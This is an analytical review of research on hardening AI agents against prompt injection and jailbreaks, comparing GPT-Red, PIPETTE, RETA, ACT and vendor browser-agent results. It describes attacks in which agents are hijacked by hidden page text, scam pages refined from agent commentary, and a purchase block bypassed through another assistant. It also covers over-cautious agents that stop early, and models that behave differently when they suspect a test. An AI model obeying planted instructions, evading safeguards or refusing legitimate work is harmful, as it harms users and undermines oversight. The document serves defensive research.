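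The published rate is an average over attempts, so GPT-Red may eventually succeed in a larger share of scenarios. For the same reason, the rate isn't directly comparable with the 84% of scenarios GPT-Red broke against GPT-5.1. However, the test didn't include the safeguards that surround the model in OpenAI's products, which would stop some attacks.

The human attacks are a more direct test of overfitting, because GPT-Red didn't write them. After a human reviewer corrected one grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted all of them. But people wrote these attacks for models available in 2025, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 behaved. People had rarely succeeded against GPT-5.1 either, which left less room for improvement. The test shows that training on GPT-Red's attacks didn't leave GPT-5.6 vulnerable to old human attacks, but not how the same people would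 do against it today.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% is the largest improvement in the paper, but it comes from the narrowest test. GPT-Red often imitates the model's reasoning, so GPT-5.6 had probably practised against this strategy many times. The attacks were direct injections in a chat, with no web page or tool output. They came from an attacker that specialized in strong versions of the strategy, and if it trained against models that resembled GPT-5.1, that training partly explains GPT-5.1's very low score. The result does show that training can almost eliminate a known weakness, even one that a capable attacker exploits very reliably.

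Wallace and colleagues also tested direct injections from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people try to talk a model out of its instructions. GPT-5.6 resisted these better than GPT-5.1 did, which is further evidence that its improvement isn't limited to GPT-Red's attacks.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of GPT-Red. GPT-5.1 had substantial robustness training without attacks from strong automated attackers, but it is also five releases older than GPT-5.6. The most useful control would be a second GPT-5.6 trained the same way but only on human and templated attacks. OpenAI hasn't published one, which is understandable given the cost of such a run.

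### AdvGRPO's unfamiliar jailbreaks

The co-trained defender in Microsoft's AdvGRPO gives a clearer picture of uneven robustness, though it is a chat model and the attacks are jailbreaks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender against a 14-billion-parameter attacker, then tested it on four outside collections:

| Test set | Attack success before | After co-training | Reduction |
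|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| Do-Anything-Now | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

Training clearly helped on all four sets, so the defender had learned more than how to resist the attacker it was trained on. The benefit was far smaller on Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks unlike those in training. This weakness wasn't limited to one run. In a separate experiment with three random seeds, the success rate on that set averaged 22.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points.

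Training against a stronger attacker did not fix the overfitting. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with the larger one, attack success on WildJailbreak fell from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the drop on Do-Anything-Now, from 25.7% to 24.0%, was well within the variation between seeds. One would expect this if the larger attacker wrote better versions of the same few framings.

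Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the attacker's narrow range may explain the weakness, but they didn't test this by training the same defender against a more varied attacker. AdvGame, an earlier co-training method that updates its models with preference optimization, reduced attack success on Do-Anything-Now to 10.3% with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, so the set isn't especially hard to defend against. AdvGame's defender also refused more harmless requests, which probably explains some of its advantage.

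### A new attacker for each hardened model

Neither the PIPETTE paper nor the GPT-Red paper reports training a new attacker against the finished model. He et al. leave further rounds to future work and suspect that an attacker starting from the original agent would succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn much.

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) ran this test on five open reasoning models in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*. The models had no tools and answered single prompts, each containing an instruction and some data with an injection in it. The defences learned from 500 examples of two simple kinds, a bare inserted instruction and a forged reply followed by a new instruction, so no trained attacker was involved until the evaluation.

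Shah and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a model to behave as if the injection weren't there. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the output. The model learns to reproduce, on the attacked prompt, the reasoning and answer that the original model gave on the clean one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. It minimizes:

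Σ over layers ℓ and positions t of ‖h(attacked)[ℓ, t] − h₀(clean)[ℓ, t]‖²

Here h is the model in training and h₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The positions are the last few tokens (typically about six) before the model starts to reason. These tokens are identical in both prompts. If the hidden states at these positions match, the model starts reasoning in nearly the same state as it would without the injection.

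After training the defences, Shah and colleagues used GRPO to train a separate 1.5-billion-parameter attacker against each version of each model. Each attacker was trained only to make the model begin its reply with a particular word. It then wrote eight injections for each of 108 new examples, and the researchers counted an example as broken if any of the eight worked.

The undefended models broke on nearly every example. For GPT-OSS-20B, the choice between the two defences depended on which test one looked at:

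| Attack on GPT-OSS-20B | Success against BCT | Success against ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks, Open-Prompt-Injection benchmark | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| Newly trained attacker, any of eight attempts | 57.4% | 37.0% |

BCT did better on the stored attacks by a wide margin, so a developer relying on them would have chosen the model that was easier for a new attacker to break. With 108 examples, the 20-point gap in the bottom row is about three standard errors, so sample size is less of a problem than it was in PIPETTE's opening study. A second attacker trained from a different seed might still give a different gap.

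The jump from 4.4% to 57.4% exaggerates BCT's decline, because the rows use different benchmarks and the new attacker gets eight attempts per example. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of working, the attacker would break about 57% of examples. If some examples are easier to break than others, the average success rate per attempt must be above 10% to reach the same total.

On Gemma-4-E4B-it, both defences brought the success rate of stored attacks close to zero, but newly trained attackers succeeded against both. ACT resisted the new attackers better than BCT on four of the five models, though only slightly on Gemma. On Phi-4-reasoning, BCT resisted them better, but the model lost much of its accuracy on clean tasks.

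A further experiment, on jailbreaks, suggests why BCT, the output-based defence, was more brittle. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had decided to comply. The BCT model often followed it and gave the harmful answer, while the ACT model kept refusing. The BCT model seems to depend on a safe line of reasoning it learned in training, so it fails when that reasoning is replaced. GPT-Red exploits a similar dependence when it imitates a model's own thoughts, but it can only plant text and can't overwrite the reasoning.

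The new attackers' results may well understate how vulnerable the defended models were. Shah and colleagues trained each attacker for 1,200 steps, a number they based on when rewards levelled off against undefended models. An attacker facing a hardened model has fewer successes to learn from and would normally need longer. Each attacker's prompt also included examples from 16 handwritten injection patterns, which gave it a good start but may have kept it close to familiar strategies. Shah and colleagues have not yet tested either defence on agents that use tools or read untrusted documents partway through a task.

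## Rewarding the agent for resisting and still finishing the task

Training against a strong attacker can make an agent stop whenever a page contains an instruction. Harmless pages are full of instructions to accept cookies, enter a postcode or click to continue, so such an agent would be useless on the web.

A filter can block almost all injections and still keep an agent from finishing its tasks. In the PIPETTE paper, He and colleagues added PromptGuard, a classifier that screens what an agent reads, to an otherwise undefended Qwen3-4B agent and tested it against ChatInject's stored attacks. Attack success fell from 46.2% to 0.2%, but the agent finished only 16.2% of its users' tasks, about half as many as without the filter, because PromptGuard discards the whole tool output when it detects an injection. With no attack present, the agent finished 63.9% of tasks, slightly more than without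 the filter, so a test on clean tasks alone would have missed the problem.

### One reward, four outcomes

Let U be 1 if the agent completes the user's task and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the same for the attacker's task. When He and colleagues train an agent by reinforcement learning, an attacked run earns:

reward = U × (1 − A)

On a clean task, the reward is just U. The out-of-office task from earlier gives these scores:

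| What the agent does | U | A | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the planted email and writes the reply | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stops, or declines to continue | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sends the resignation letter and never writes the reply | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sends the letter and also writes the reply | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent gets no reward for refusing, or for finishing the user's task after doing the attacker's. But every failure gets the same zero, whatever went wrong. Suppose GRPO runs the agent six times on one task, and two runs finish safely, two stop early and two end in a hijacking. Each safe run gets an advantage of +1.41 and each of the other four gets −0.71. The agent should have been more suspicious in the hijacked runs and less suspicious in the ones that stopped early, but the training signal is the same for both. The advantage also applies to every step in a run, so in a hijacked run, sensible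 steps such as opening the right form become less likely along with the step that sent the letter.

He and colleagues warn that agents trained on such scores can learn to give up whenever data looks suspicious. Stopping never scores higher than continuing, so the reward doesn't directly encourage this. If agents do become too cautious, the more likely cause is a reward too coarse to correct them.

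### Copying clean runs or learning from its own

The alternative is imitation, which trains the agent to repeat the actions recorded in a clean run even though the context now contains an injection. The training loss is:

loss = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | H′ₜ)

Here aₜ is the recorded action at step t, H′ₜ is the context with the injection in it, and π is the probability the agent gives that action. Every step has a correct answer, so the training signal is much more detailed than a single score. But the recording covers only one path through the task. If the agent opens a different email first, it has no example of how to recover. In reinforcement learning, the agent chooses its own actions and the reward is based on what it did.

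He and colleagues measured the cost on AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks, so one task is worth about one percentage point:

| Model and benign utility before training | Source of the attacks | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 61.86% | RL-Hammer | 49.48% | 54.64% |
| | PISmith | 53.61% | 60.82% |
| | PIPETTE | 58.76% | 59.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 40.21% | RL-Hammer | 15.46% | 29.90% |
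| | PISmith | 16.49% | 25.77% |
| | PIPETTE | 29.90% | 35.05% |

Reinforcement learning preserved more ability than imitation in all six comparisons, though the difference was only one task for Qwen with PIPETTE's attacks. Imitation on the older collections reduced Llama's completed tasks from 39 to 15 or 16, which probably explains some of the resulting agents' apparent resistance to hijacking.

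The choice of training attacks also affected utility. Among agents trained by imitation, those trained on PIPETTE's collection kept more of their ability than those trained on either of the other two collections. He et al. don't explain why.

### Guidance for individual tokens

PIPETTE's own training method adds two things to the reward. The first is a score for the agent's reasoning. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest observation tries to redirect it and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorized. Observations may supply data for that goal, such as an account number on an invoice the user asked it to pay, but may not introduce a new goal. The agent learns the format of these checks from 384 demonstrations written by the untrained model. During reinforcement learning, a judge model scores both checks at every step, and this score counts half as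 much as the main reward.

The second addition uses the developer's knowledge of the injection to tell the agent which parts of a run went wrong. After the agent has acted, the software calculates how likely it would have been to write each token under two extra instructions. One quotes the injection and tells the agent to ignore it, and the other quotes it and tells the agent to obey. The token's score is:

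score = log [ p(token | told to ignore) / p(token | told to obey) ]

A token ten times as likely under the first instruction as under the second scores about +2.3, and a token ten times as likely under the second scores about −2.3. The software subtracts the batch average, limits the result to between −2 and +2, and adds a tenth of it to the run's advantage. If the batch average is zero, tokens in a hijacked run with an advantage of −0.71 end up between −0.91 and −0.51. Training penalizes the words that address a letter to the chief executive more than the words that open the reply form. The scores also let the agent learn when all six runs fail with equal rewards.

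Using two instructions matters because adding any instruction changes what the model writes. With only the safe instruction, the agent might earn reward for matching that instruction's format, such as by ending its reasoning early. Comparing the two should cancel much of that effect. The comparison is probably better at identifying hijackings than at identifying early stops, though, because neither instruction makes stopping likely.

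*SecOPD* (2026) takes token-level guidance from a different source, a teacher model that reads the same context with the injection removed. The agent still sees the injection and learns to match the teacher's token probabilities. For Qwen3.6-27B, *SecOPD* reports that PISmith's attacks succeeded 9.0% of the time with its method, compared with 94.0% with Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, whose tool-calling tasks were unlike anything in *SecOPD*'s training, the rates were much closer, at 4.7% and 5.5% respectively. He et al. prefer to keep the injection in the context for both of their instructions, so that the agent learns to recognize it while still using the data around it.

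An experiment on Qwen3-4B tested PIPETTE's additions one at a time, using ChatInject's stored attacks:

| Training | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With reasoning | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With reasoning and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

The outcome reward accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success. Reasoning mainly helped the agent finish its work under attack, a gain of 11 points. The main benefit of the token scores was that the agent completed four more of the 97 clean tasks. That difference could easily be chance in a single training run, particularly because the scores apply only after an injection has appeared.

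### PIPETTE's results with utility included

Under five kinds of stored attack, PIPETTE's tool-calling agents changed as follows:

| Model | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | 44.5% → 57.9% | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 33.0% → 39.0% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 79.0% → 81.2% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
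| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 25.0% → 24.2% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

Benign utility hardly changed on any model. SecOPD's released version of Qwen3.6-27B completed 84.5% of the clean tasks, nine points below the undefended model, although *SecOPD* reports a loss of a few points.

PIPETTE prevented nearly all hijackings of GPT-OSS-20B, but the agent finished no more of its users' tasks than before. The published rates imply that the share of attacked runs in which it completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's rose from at most 53% to at least 74%. He and colleagues accurately call the utility comparable, but training seems to have replaced many hijackings with other failures. The agent's weakness explains some of those failures, since it completed only half of the clean tasks.

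Utility under adaptive attack needs careful reading, because it includes runs in which the agent also did the attacker's task. The next table adds utility to the earlier results from the population-based search on the 40 weak spots. Its last column gives the range of safe completions that the two published rates allow:

| Model and defence | Hijacked | User's task finished | Finished without a hijacking |
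|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 70.0% | 97.5% | 27.5–30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 30.0% | 92.5% | 62.5–70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 90.0% | 85–90% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 92.5% | 85.0% | 0–7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 10.0% | 82.5% | 72.5–82.5% |

PIPETTE appears to lower Qwen3.6-27B's utility by 7.5 points, but the undefended model was also hijacked in most of the tasks it completed. GPT-OSS-20B also looks much better here than it did under stored attacks, partly because He and colleagues favoured cases in which an agent had finished the user's task under attack.

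### RETA's separate rewards

RETA, the earlier defence from the same researchers, also trains the agent to reason about whether its actions follow from the user's task. Its first demonstrations come from runs in which the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's. The untrained model rewrites each run so that the agent completes only the user's task. These are good starting examples because a refusal would discard the agent's work on the user's task.

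Reinforcement learning then scores whole runs, as in PIPETTE, but He and colleagues reward resistance and task completion separately. An agent that stops early earns the resistance reward but not the completion reward. If the two rewards are given equal weight for illustration, a safe run among the same six runs as before gets a combined advantage of +2.12, a stopped run gets 0, and a run that was hijacked and left the user's task undone gets −2.12. The two kinds of failure therefore now receive different scores.

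But separate rewards can also train the agent to stop instead of finishing the task. Suppose attackers hijack four of the six runs, the agent stops in the other two, and none of the six finishes the user's task. PIPETTE's outcome reward is zero for all six, so the agent learns nothing from them. With RETA's rewards, the two runs that stopped get +1.41, so the agent learns to stop more often, at least until it finds a way to finish.

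The errors that remained after training fit this concern. When He and colleagues examined RETA's failures, they found that the agent sometimes treated all outside data as unusable, even when the user's task depended on it. On clean tasks, it sometimes left out required details or stopped early. They also found the opposite problem, where the agent correctly described an instruction as untrusted and then followed it. They attribute both problems to scoring only complete runs and propose rewarding individual steps. They don't say how common either problem was.

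The wording of RETA's check may explain part of the caution. It requires each planned action to be derivable from the user's task alone, and an agent could take that to forbid using an account number it found in an email. PIPETTE's later wording explicitly allows such data.

The next table compares RETA with Meta-SecAlign. The adaptive figures average six attacks on 40 vulnerable cases for each model, and the stored figures average five attacks:

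| | Adaptive attack success | Utility under adaptive attack | Stored attack success | Utility under stored attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no defence | 32.1% | 57.5% | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Meta-SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 3.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 2.9% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 14.2% | 47.1% | 13.5% | 33.0% | 48.5% |
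| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 5.0% | 47.9% | 2.7% | 35.1% | 46.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RETA | 3.8% | 49.2% | 1.8% | 36.3% | 45.4% |

RETA has the lowest attack success throughout, but it doesn't always do best at finishing the task while resisting the attack. The adaptive tests on Qwen3-4B cover 240 attacked cases. Meta-SecAlign's agent finished the user's task in 166 and was hijacked in 30, so it finished without being hijacked in at least 136. RETA's agent finished the task in only 134, including any cases where it was also hijacked. RETA is still the better choice if a hijacking does much more harm than an unfinished task, as it would for an agent with access to a bank account.

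Comparisons between the RETA and PIPETTE papers are less reliable. Meta-SecAlign's Llama agent completed 46.4% of the clean tasks in one paper and 29.9% in the other, while the undefended Llama completed 48.5% and 40.2%. Differences in setup can evidently change scores by more than many of the gains the papers report.

### What OpenAI published about GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues reward the defender for finishing its original task, which should discourage needless refusals. GPT-5.6 was also trained on a wide range of ordinary tasks.

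The GPT-Red paper says that its evaluations measure over-refusal as well as robustness, and that GPT-5.6 should keep its general capabilities, but it gives no results for over-refusal or general capabilities. It reports how often GPT-5.6 resisted attacks without specifying whether a run that merely stopped would count as a success.

The paper's printed examples are mildly reassuring, but there are too few to show how often the model finishes the user's task. In one, GPT-5.6 correctly answers a question about Apple's accounts and ignores an instruction to upload credentials. In another, it dismisses the planted text and plans to continue with the market data the user wanted.

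OpenAI added injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card on August 3, 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks and failed more often in tests with agents and outside content. These figures measure whether the model resisted the attacks, not whether it finished its tasks.

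In the system card, OpenAI acknowledges that some safeguards against harmful cyber activity can inconvenience ordinary users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This provides little evidence about the effects of injection training. Measuring those effects would require comparing versions of GPT-5.6 trained with and without GPT-Red's attacks, on tasks with and without injections.

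## What is known about hardened browser agents in use

PIPETTE, RETA and CoER hardened agents that call functions and read text. Commercial browser agents work on longer, partly visual pages, and their developers publish more about test results than about training. Most of the evidence on these products therefore comes from the developers' tests and from outsiders who have hijacked the agents.

### What changes in a browser

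A function-calling agent receives an injection as text in a tool output. *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, which describes how Google tests Chrome's agent, notes that a browser agent may take in the rendered page, its underlying code and any functions the site offers to agents. An attacker can plant instructions in any of these, at any step of a task.

A browser agent that reads only a page's code misses words drawn inside a photograph, while one that works only from screenshots misses accessibility labels, which are descriptions in the code meant for screen readers. An agent that uses both code and screenshots can fall for an injection in either, so it needs training on both.

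Each test of an injection also takes longer because the agent has to load pages, look at them and click through the task, and the software must then restore every site the agent changed. RL-Hammer's attacker wrote about 99,000 injections during training. If, for illustration, each took a minute to test in a browser, a single target would require about 1,650 hours of browser time. Developers can run many browsers at once, but they still pay for all of them, and the cost multiplies if the attacker tests several drafts before each submission.

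### Attacks drawn as pictures

GPT-Red trained partly on tasks where the attack is an image. Wallace and colleagues gave the attacker access to OpenAI's image generator and required it to submit only a finished picture. As with text, the attacker could test a draft on the defender, then revise the layout, the wording inside the picture or the genuine content around it.

In the screenshot tasks, which resemble the Atlas agent's work, the attacker redraws one region of the page, such as an advertisement. In other tasks, the defender searches the web or retrieves documents, and the attacker replaces or adds a picture. For example, the attacker might add a hostile note to a scanned financial page while leaving all the figures correct, or place an apparently relevant poster beside unchanged search results. In one printed example, GPT-Red produced a receipt that matched the coffee shop in the task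 and included an address for sending out stolen data as part of the design.

Confining the attacker to one region is realistic, because an advertiser controls the advertisement but not the page around it. But it leaves out attackers who control more, such as someone who buys the advertisement and also owns the site it links to. GPT-Red has had less training with images and multi-turn attacks, so GPT-5.6's strong results on text are weaker evidence of how it would perform on long tasks done from screenshots.

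### Google's synthetic web

The live web is a poor place to test a browser agent. Sites change between runs, and a hijacked agent could do real damage. Google also worries about evaluation awareness, which means that a model suspects it is in a test and behaves differently. An obviously fake web address is enough to raise that suspicion, so Google built a sandbox that hides the substitution:

1. The agent asks for a familiar site at its real address.
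2. The sandbox intercepts the connection and sends it to a proxy server on the same system.
3. The proxy returns a synthetic version of the site, with a security certificate that Google has set the sandboxed browser to trust.
4. The test software can plant an injection in the page's text, its images or its accessibility labels, at whatever point in the task the engineers choose.

Google uses language models to build the sites. A person describes what a user would do on a site, one model writes a specification, another writes the code, and others click through the result and report faults. Google uses this process because its agents often noticed when a site seemed static or unfinished. The same problem could affect adversarial training, since an agent hardened on unconvincing pages might learn to be careful only on pages that look like tests.

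CyberInsider reports that language models also generate attacks for Google's automated red-teaming. According to SecurityWeek, Google prioritizes attacks placed in advertisements and user-generated content, and those that leak credentials or trigger unwanted payments. Google Cloud announced that the company also pays outsiders up to $20,000 for verified breaches of the agent's security boundaries. It's much harder to tell how well the agent resists attacks, because Google had reported relative improvements but no absolute attack rates when VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures in early 2026.

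### OpenAI after Atlas

In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI scheduled its Atlas browser to stop working on August 9, 2026, and directed users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Shut Down Atlas Browser On August 9* (2026) also describes a cloud browser that ChatGPT can operate on its own. ChatGPT asks for approval before using a website unless the user has turned on automatic approval.

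The newest injection results are for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its training as a continuation of the GPT-Red approach, with two main tests of indirect injection:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's attacks, success per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% | 94% |
| Gray Swan's attacks, success within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 69% |

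Astra improved more against GPT-Red, the attacker that OpenAI trains with, than against attacks from outside OpenAI, though it clearly improved against those too. Partial overfitting to GPT-Red would produce this pattern, but so would the difference in scoring. If attacks almost always succeed in a few scenarios, the 15-attempt rate would stay high even if Astra improved greatly on all the others. Neither row measures browser use alone, because the Gray Swan test also covers coding and tool use, and GPT-Red's attacks cover email, files and function calls as well as web pages.

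A smaller test in the system card is closer to browsing. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task with no internet connection and put a simulated message board in the browser's local storage. Messages on the board urged the agent to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

OpenAI designed this test to study communication between agents and revised it repeatedly to bring out bad behaviour, so 52% isn't a typical rate. But Sol had resisted about 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks. A model can evidently do very well against a strong trained attacker and still obey planted text in a setting its developers built differently.

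### Anthropic's tests in Chrome

Anthropic trains Claude against a growing library of injections from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, according to its post *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. An attack that succeeds against a current model goes into the library and informs the training of later models. This resembles training in repeated rounds more than co-training, although the post doesn't explain how Anthropic builds its automated attackers.

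Two further defences work alongside the model. Probes scan the content Claude reads, and if they detect a likely injection, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion. A separate classifier then compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks actions that don't match.

Anthropic's test results show that a low attack success rate can quickly go out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an attacker that combined many techniques already known to work, and 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. On the company's current test, which uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, 16.7% succeeded against the same model with the best safeguards from the time of the first test. The comparison isn't exact because Anthropic also changed the grader and turned on extended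 thinking, but the new grader produces fewer false positives, so it is unlikely to account for the twelvefold rise.

The old probes did very little on the newer test, where the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was 17.6% without them. Of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5, 3.8% succeeded with no safeguards and none succeeded with the current probes and action classifier. With the same protection, 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic manually confirmed that those cases were low severity.

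The Decoder's headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on the system card's version of this result, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. That sample is too small to show that the problem is solved. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, attackers could still break up to about 2.3% of such scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. The scenarios also include only attacks that testers thought of. Anthropic itself claims only to defend against current attacks.

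Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes the model as more resistant to injection than its predecessor. But in tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A model can get better at resisting text planted by strangers and worse at refusing malicious users, because these are separate skills.

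### Why the figures don't make a league table

The most recent detailed figures use different attackers, rules and safeguards:

| Model and test | Source of the attacks | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect injection test | GPT-Red | Averaged per attempt | Not specified | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,810 curated attacks | 15 per scenario | "Safeguards-enabled checkpoint" | 8.5% |
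| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1,130 attacks | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser test | Professional red-teamers | 10 per scenario, averaged per attempt | None | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser test | The same | The same | Probes and action classifier | 0% |

Opus 5's 6.5-point lead over Astra in the two Gray Swan rows may not reflect a real difference, because each developer reported a different version of the benchmark. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) relays Anthropic's published comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0%. OpenAI's system card gives 27.0% for the same model. The choice of attacks and test conditions therefore moved one model's score by seven points, more than the gap between Opus 5 and Astra.

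Opus 5 is probably more resistant than Astra. Sol did ten times worse than Opus 5 in Anthropic's version, while Astra cut Sol's rate by only about two thirds in OpenAI's. This comparison assumes that Astra would improve on Sol by about as much against Anthropic's attacks as it did against OpenAI's, which nobody has tested.

The other rows don't support a ranking. Astra's 0.21% is the success rate of an attacker from the same programme that produced its training attacks. Anthropic's library includes attacks from outside red-teamers, so its browser test may also share strategies with its training. Only Anthropic's test takes place entirely in a browser. TechRepublic warned that OpenAI's earlier figures are the share of attempts that succeeded in test environments, not the probability that a real user suffers a breach. The same warning applies to all the figures here.

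### What outsiders found

In January 2026, weeks after OpenAI announced its hardened Atlas agent, the security company Zenity told OpenAI that it had hijacked Atlas. Zenity presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to Gulf News' *Browser AI flaws let hidden prompts blast spam*, the researchers asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter, and text hidden on the sign-up page led the agent to open the user's WhatsApp account and message every contact. The message invited each recipient to sign up too, so the attack could spread from user to user.

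Gulf News doesn't identify the version of the agent that Zenity attacked, so it is unclear whether the attackworked despite the December training. The finding does show that outsiders could still find a way to seriously hijack a commercial agent from a company already using a trained attacker. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in 2026 and extended them to browsing in the ChatGPT app.

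Zenity found more than 20 security problems in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and judged OpenAI's Atlas the best protected of the tools it tested. This is mildly encouraging for OpenAI's approach, but Atlas also had safeguards outside the model, and Zenity's comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of training.

Another security company, Guardio, attacked Comet, Perplexity's browser. The Hacker News reports that Comet's agent described its work in detail, including what it found suspicious about a page. Guardio fed these descriptions to a program that kept rewriting a scam page until the agent went along with it, which took less than four minutes. Because every user of a browser relies on the same agent, a page that works in the attacker's own tests should also work on other people's copies.

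Guardio's result suggests that OpenAI's attacker gains less from reading hidden reasoning when the agent reveals more to everyone else. The agent's running commentary may not include all of its reasoning, but it was enough to guide Guardio's revisions.

The training described so far also only partly covers the scam page. An agent trained on injections learns to ignore instructions that don't come from its user, but a convincing fake shop may not contain any. If the user has asked for a refund and the page looks like the place to claim one, entering the user's password seems to serve the user's goal. An agent that ignored every planted instruction could still make that mistake, so developers would need to train it on deceptive pages as well.

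### Safeguards outside the model

OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved and says the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. Simon Willison went further in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* in August 2025, writing that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". The agents have improved a great deal since then, and that forecast now looks too strong for low-risk tasks. But trained models still fail at a low rate, and some failures are too harmful to accept even rarely.

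The argument for other safeguards is that they operate outside the model that reads untrusted pages. Google calls the model that plans Chrome's actions "inherently vulnerable" because it has to read such pages. Google therefore has a second model check the planned actions without seeing that content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. A limit like that should have stopped the WhatsApp attack, since signing up for a newsletter doesn't require a messaging account.

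Layers of defence help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose an agent follows 4% of injections and a classifier misses 5% of the resulting actions. If the failures are independent, only 0.2% of injections get through. An attacker who can test against both layers will look for injections that beat both, and the combined rate may be much closer to 4%. Developers should therefore train their attacker model against the whole product, not just the agent.

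Confirmations give the user a chance to stop a consequential action. OpenAI's deployed agents have a written policy on when to ask, and the Astra system card compares agents with and without it on computer and browser tasks. These tasks involve confusing permissions and ambiguous instructions, so the figures are only indirect evidence about injection:

| Share of runs with an unintended outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
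|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorized transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, data exfiltration | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy made a large difference to Sol but a small one to Astra, which was already more careful, and it didn't reduce Astra's data leaks. It also works only if the agent follows it. A hijacked agent might skip the question, so the most dangerous actions need a check that the agent can't bypass.

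People also tire of approving every click. Anthropic now lets its classifier approve actions in Chrome by default, though users can switch back to manual approval. This makes the agent much more useful, but it means another model reviews actions instead of a person, and that model needs adversarial testing too.

Zenity researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in a signed-in user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Amazon's own shopping assistant to complete the order, and the assistant did. A check on the agent's own purchases is therefore not enough if the agent can ask another system to buy something.

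Limiting access avoids this problem. OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out whenever a task allows it, or to log in only to the sites the task needs. Without a signed-in WhatsApp or Amazon account, the agent in Zenity's experiments would have had no contacts to message and no account to charge. But many of the tasks people want to delegate require an account. For example, an agent needs access to the mailbox to set up an out-of-office reply, and that access lets a malicious email there hijack it.
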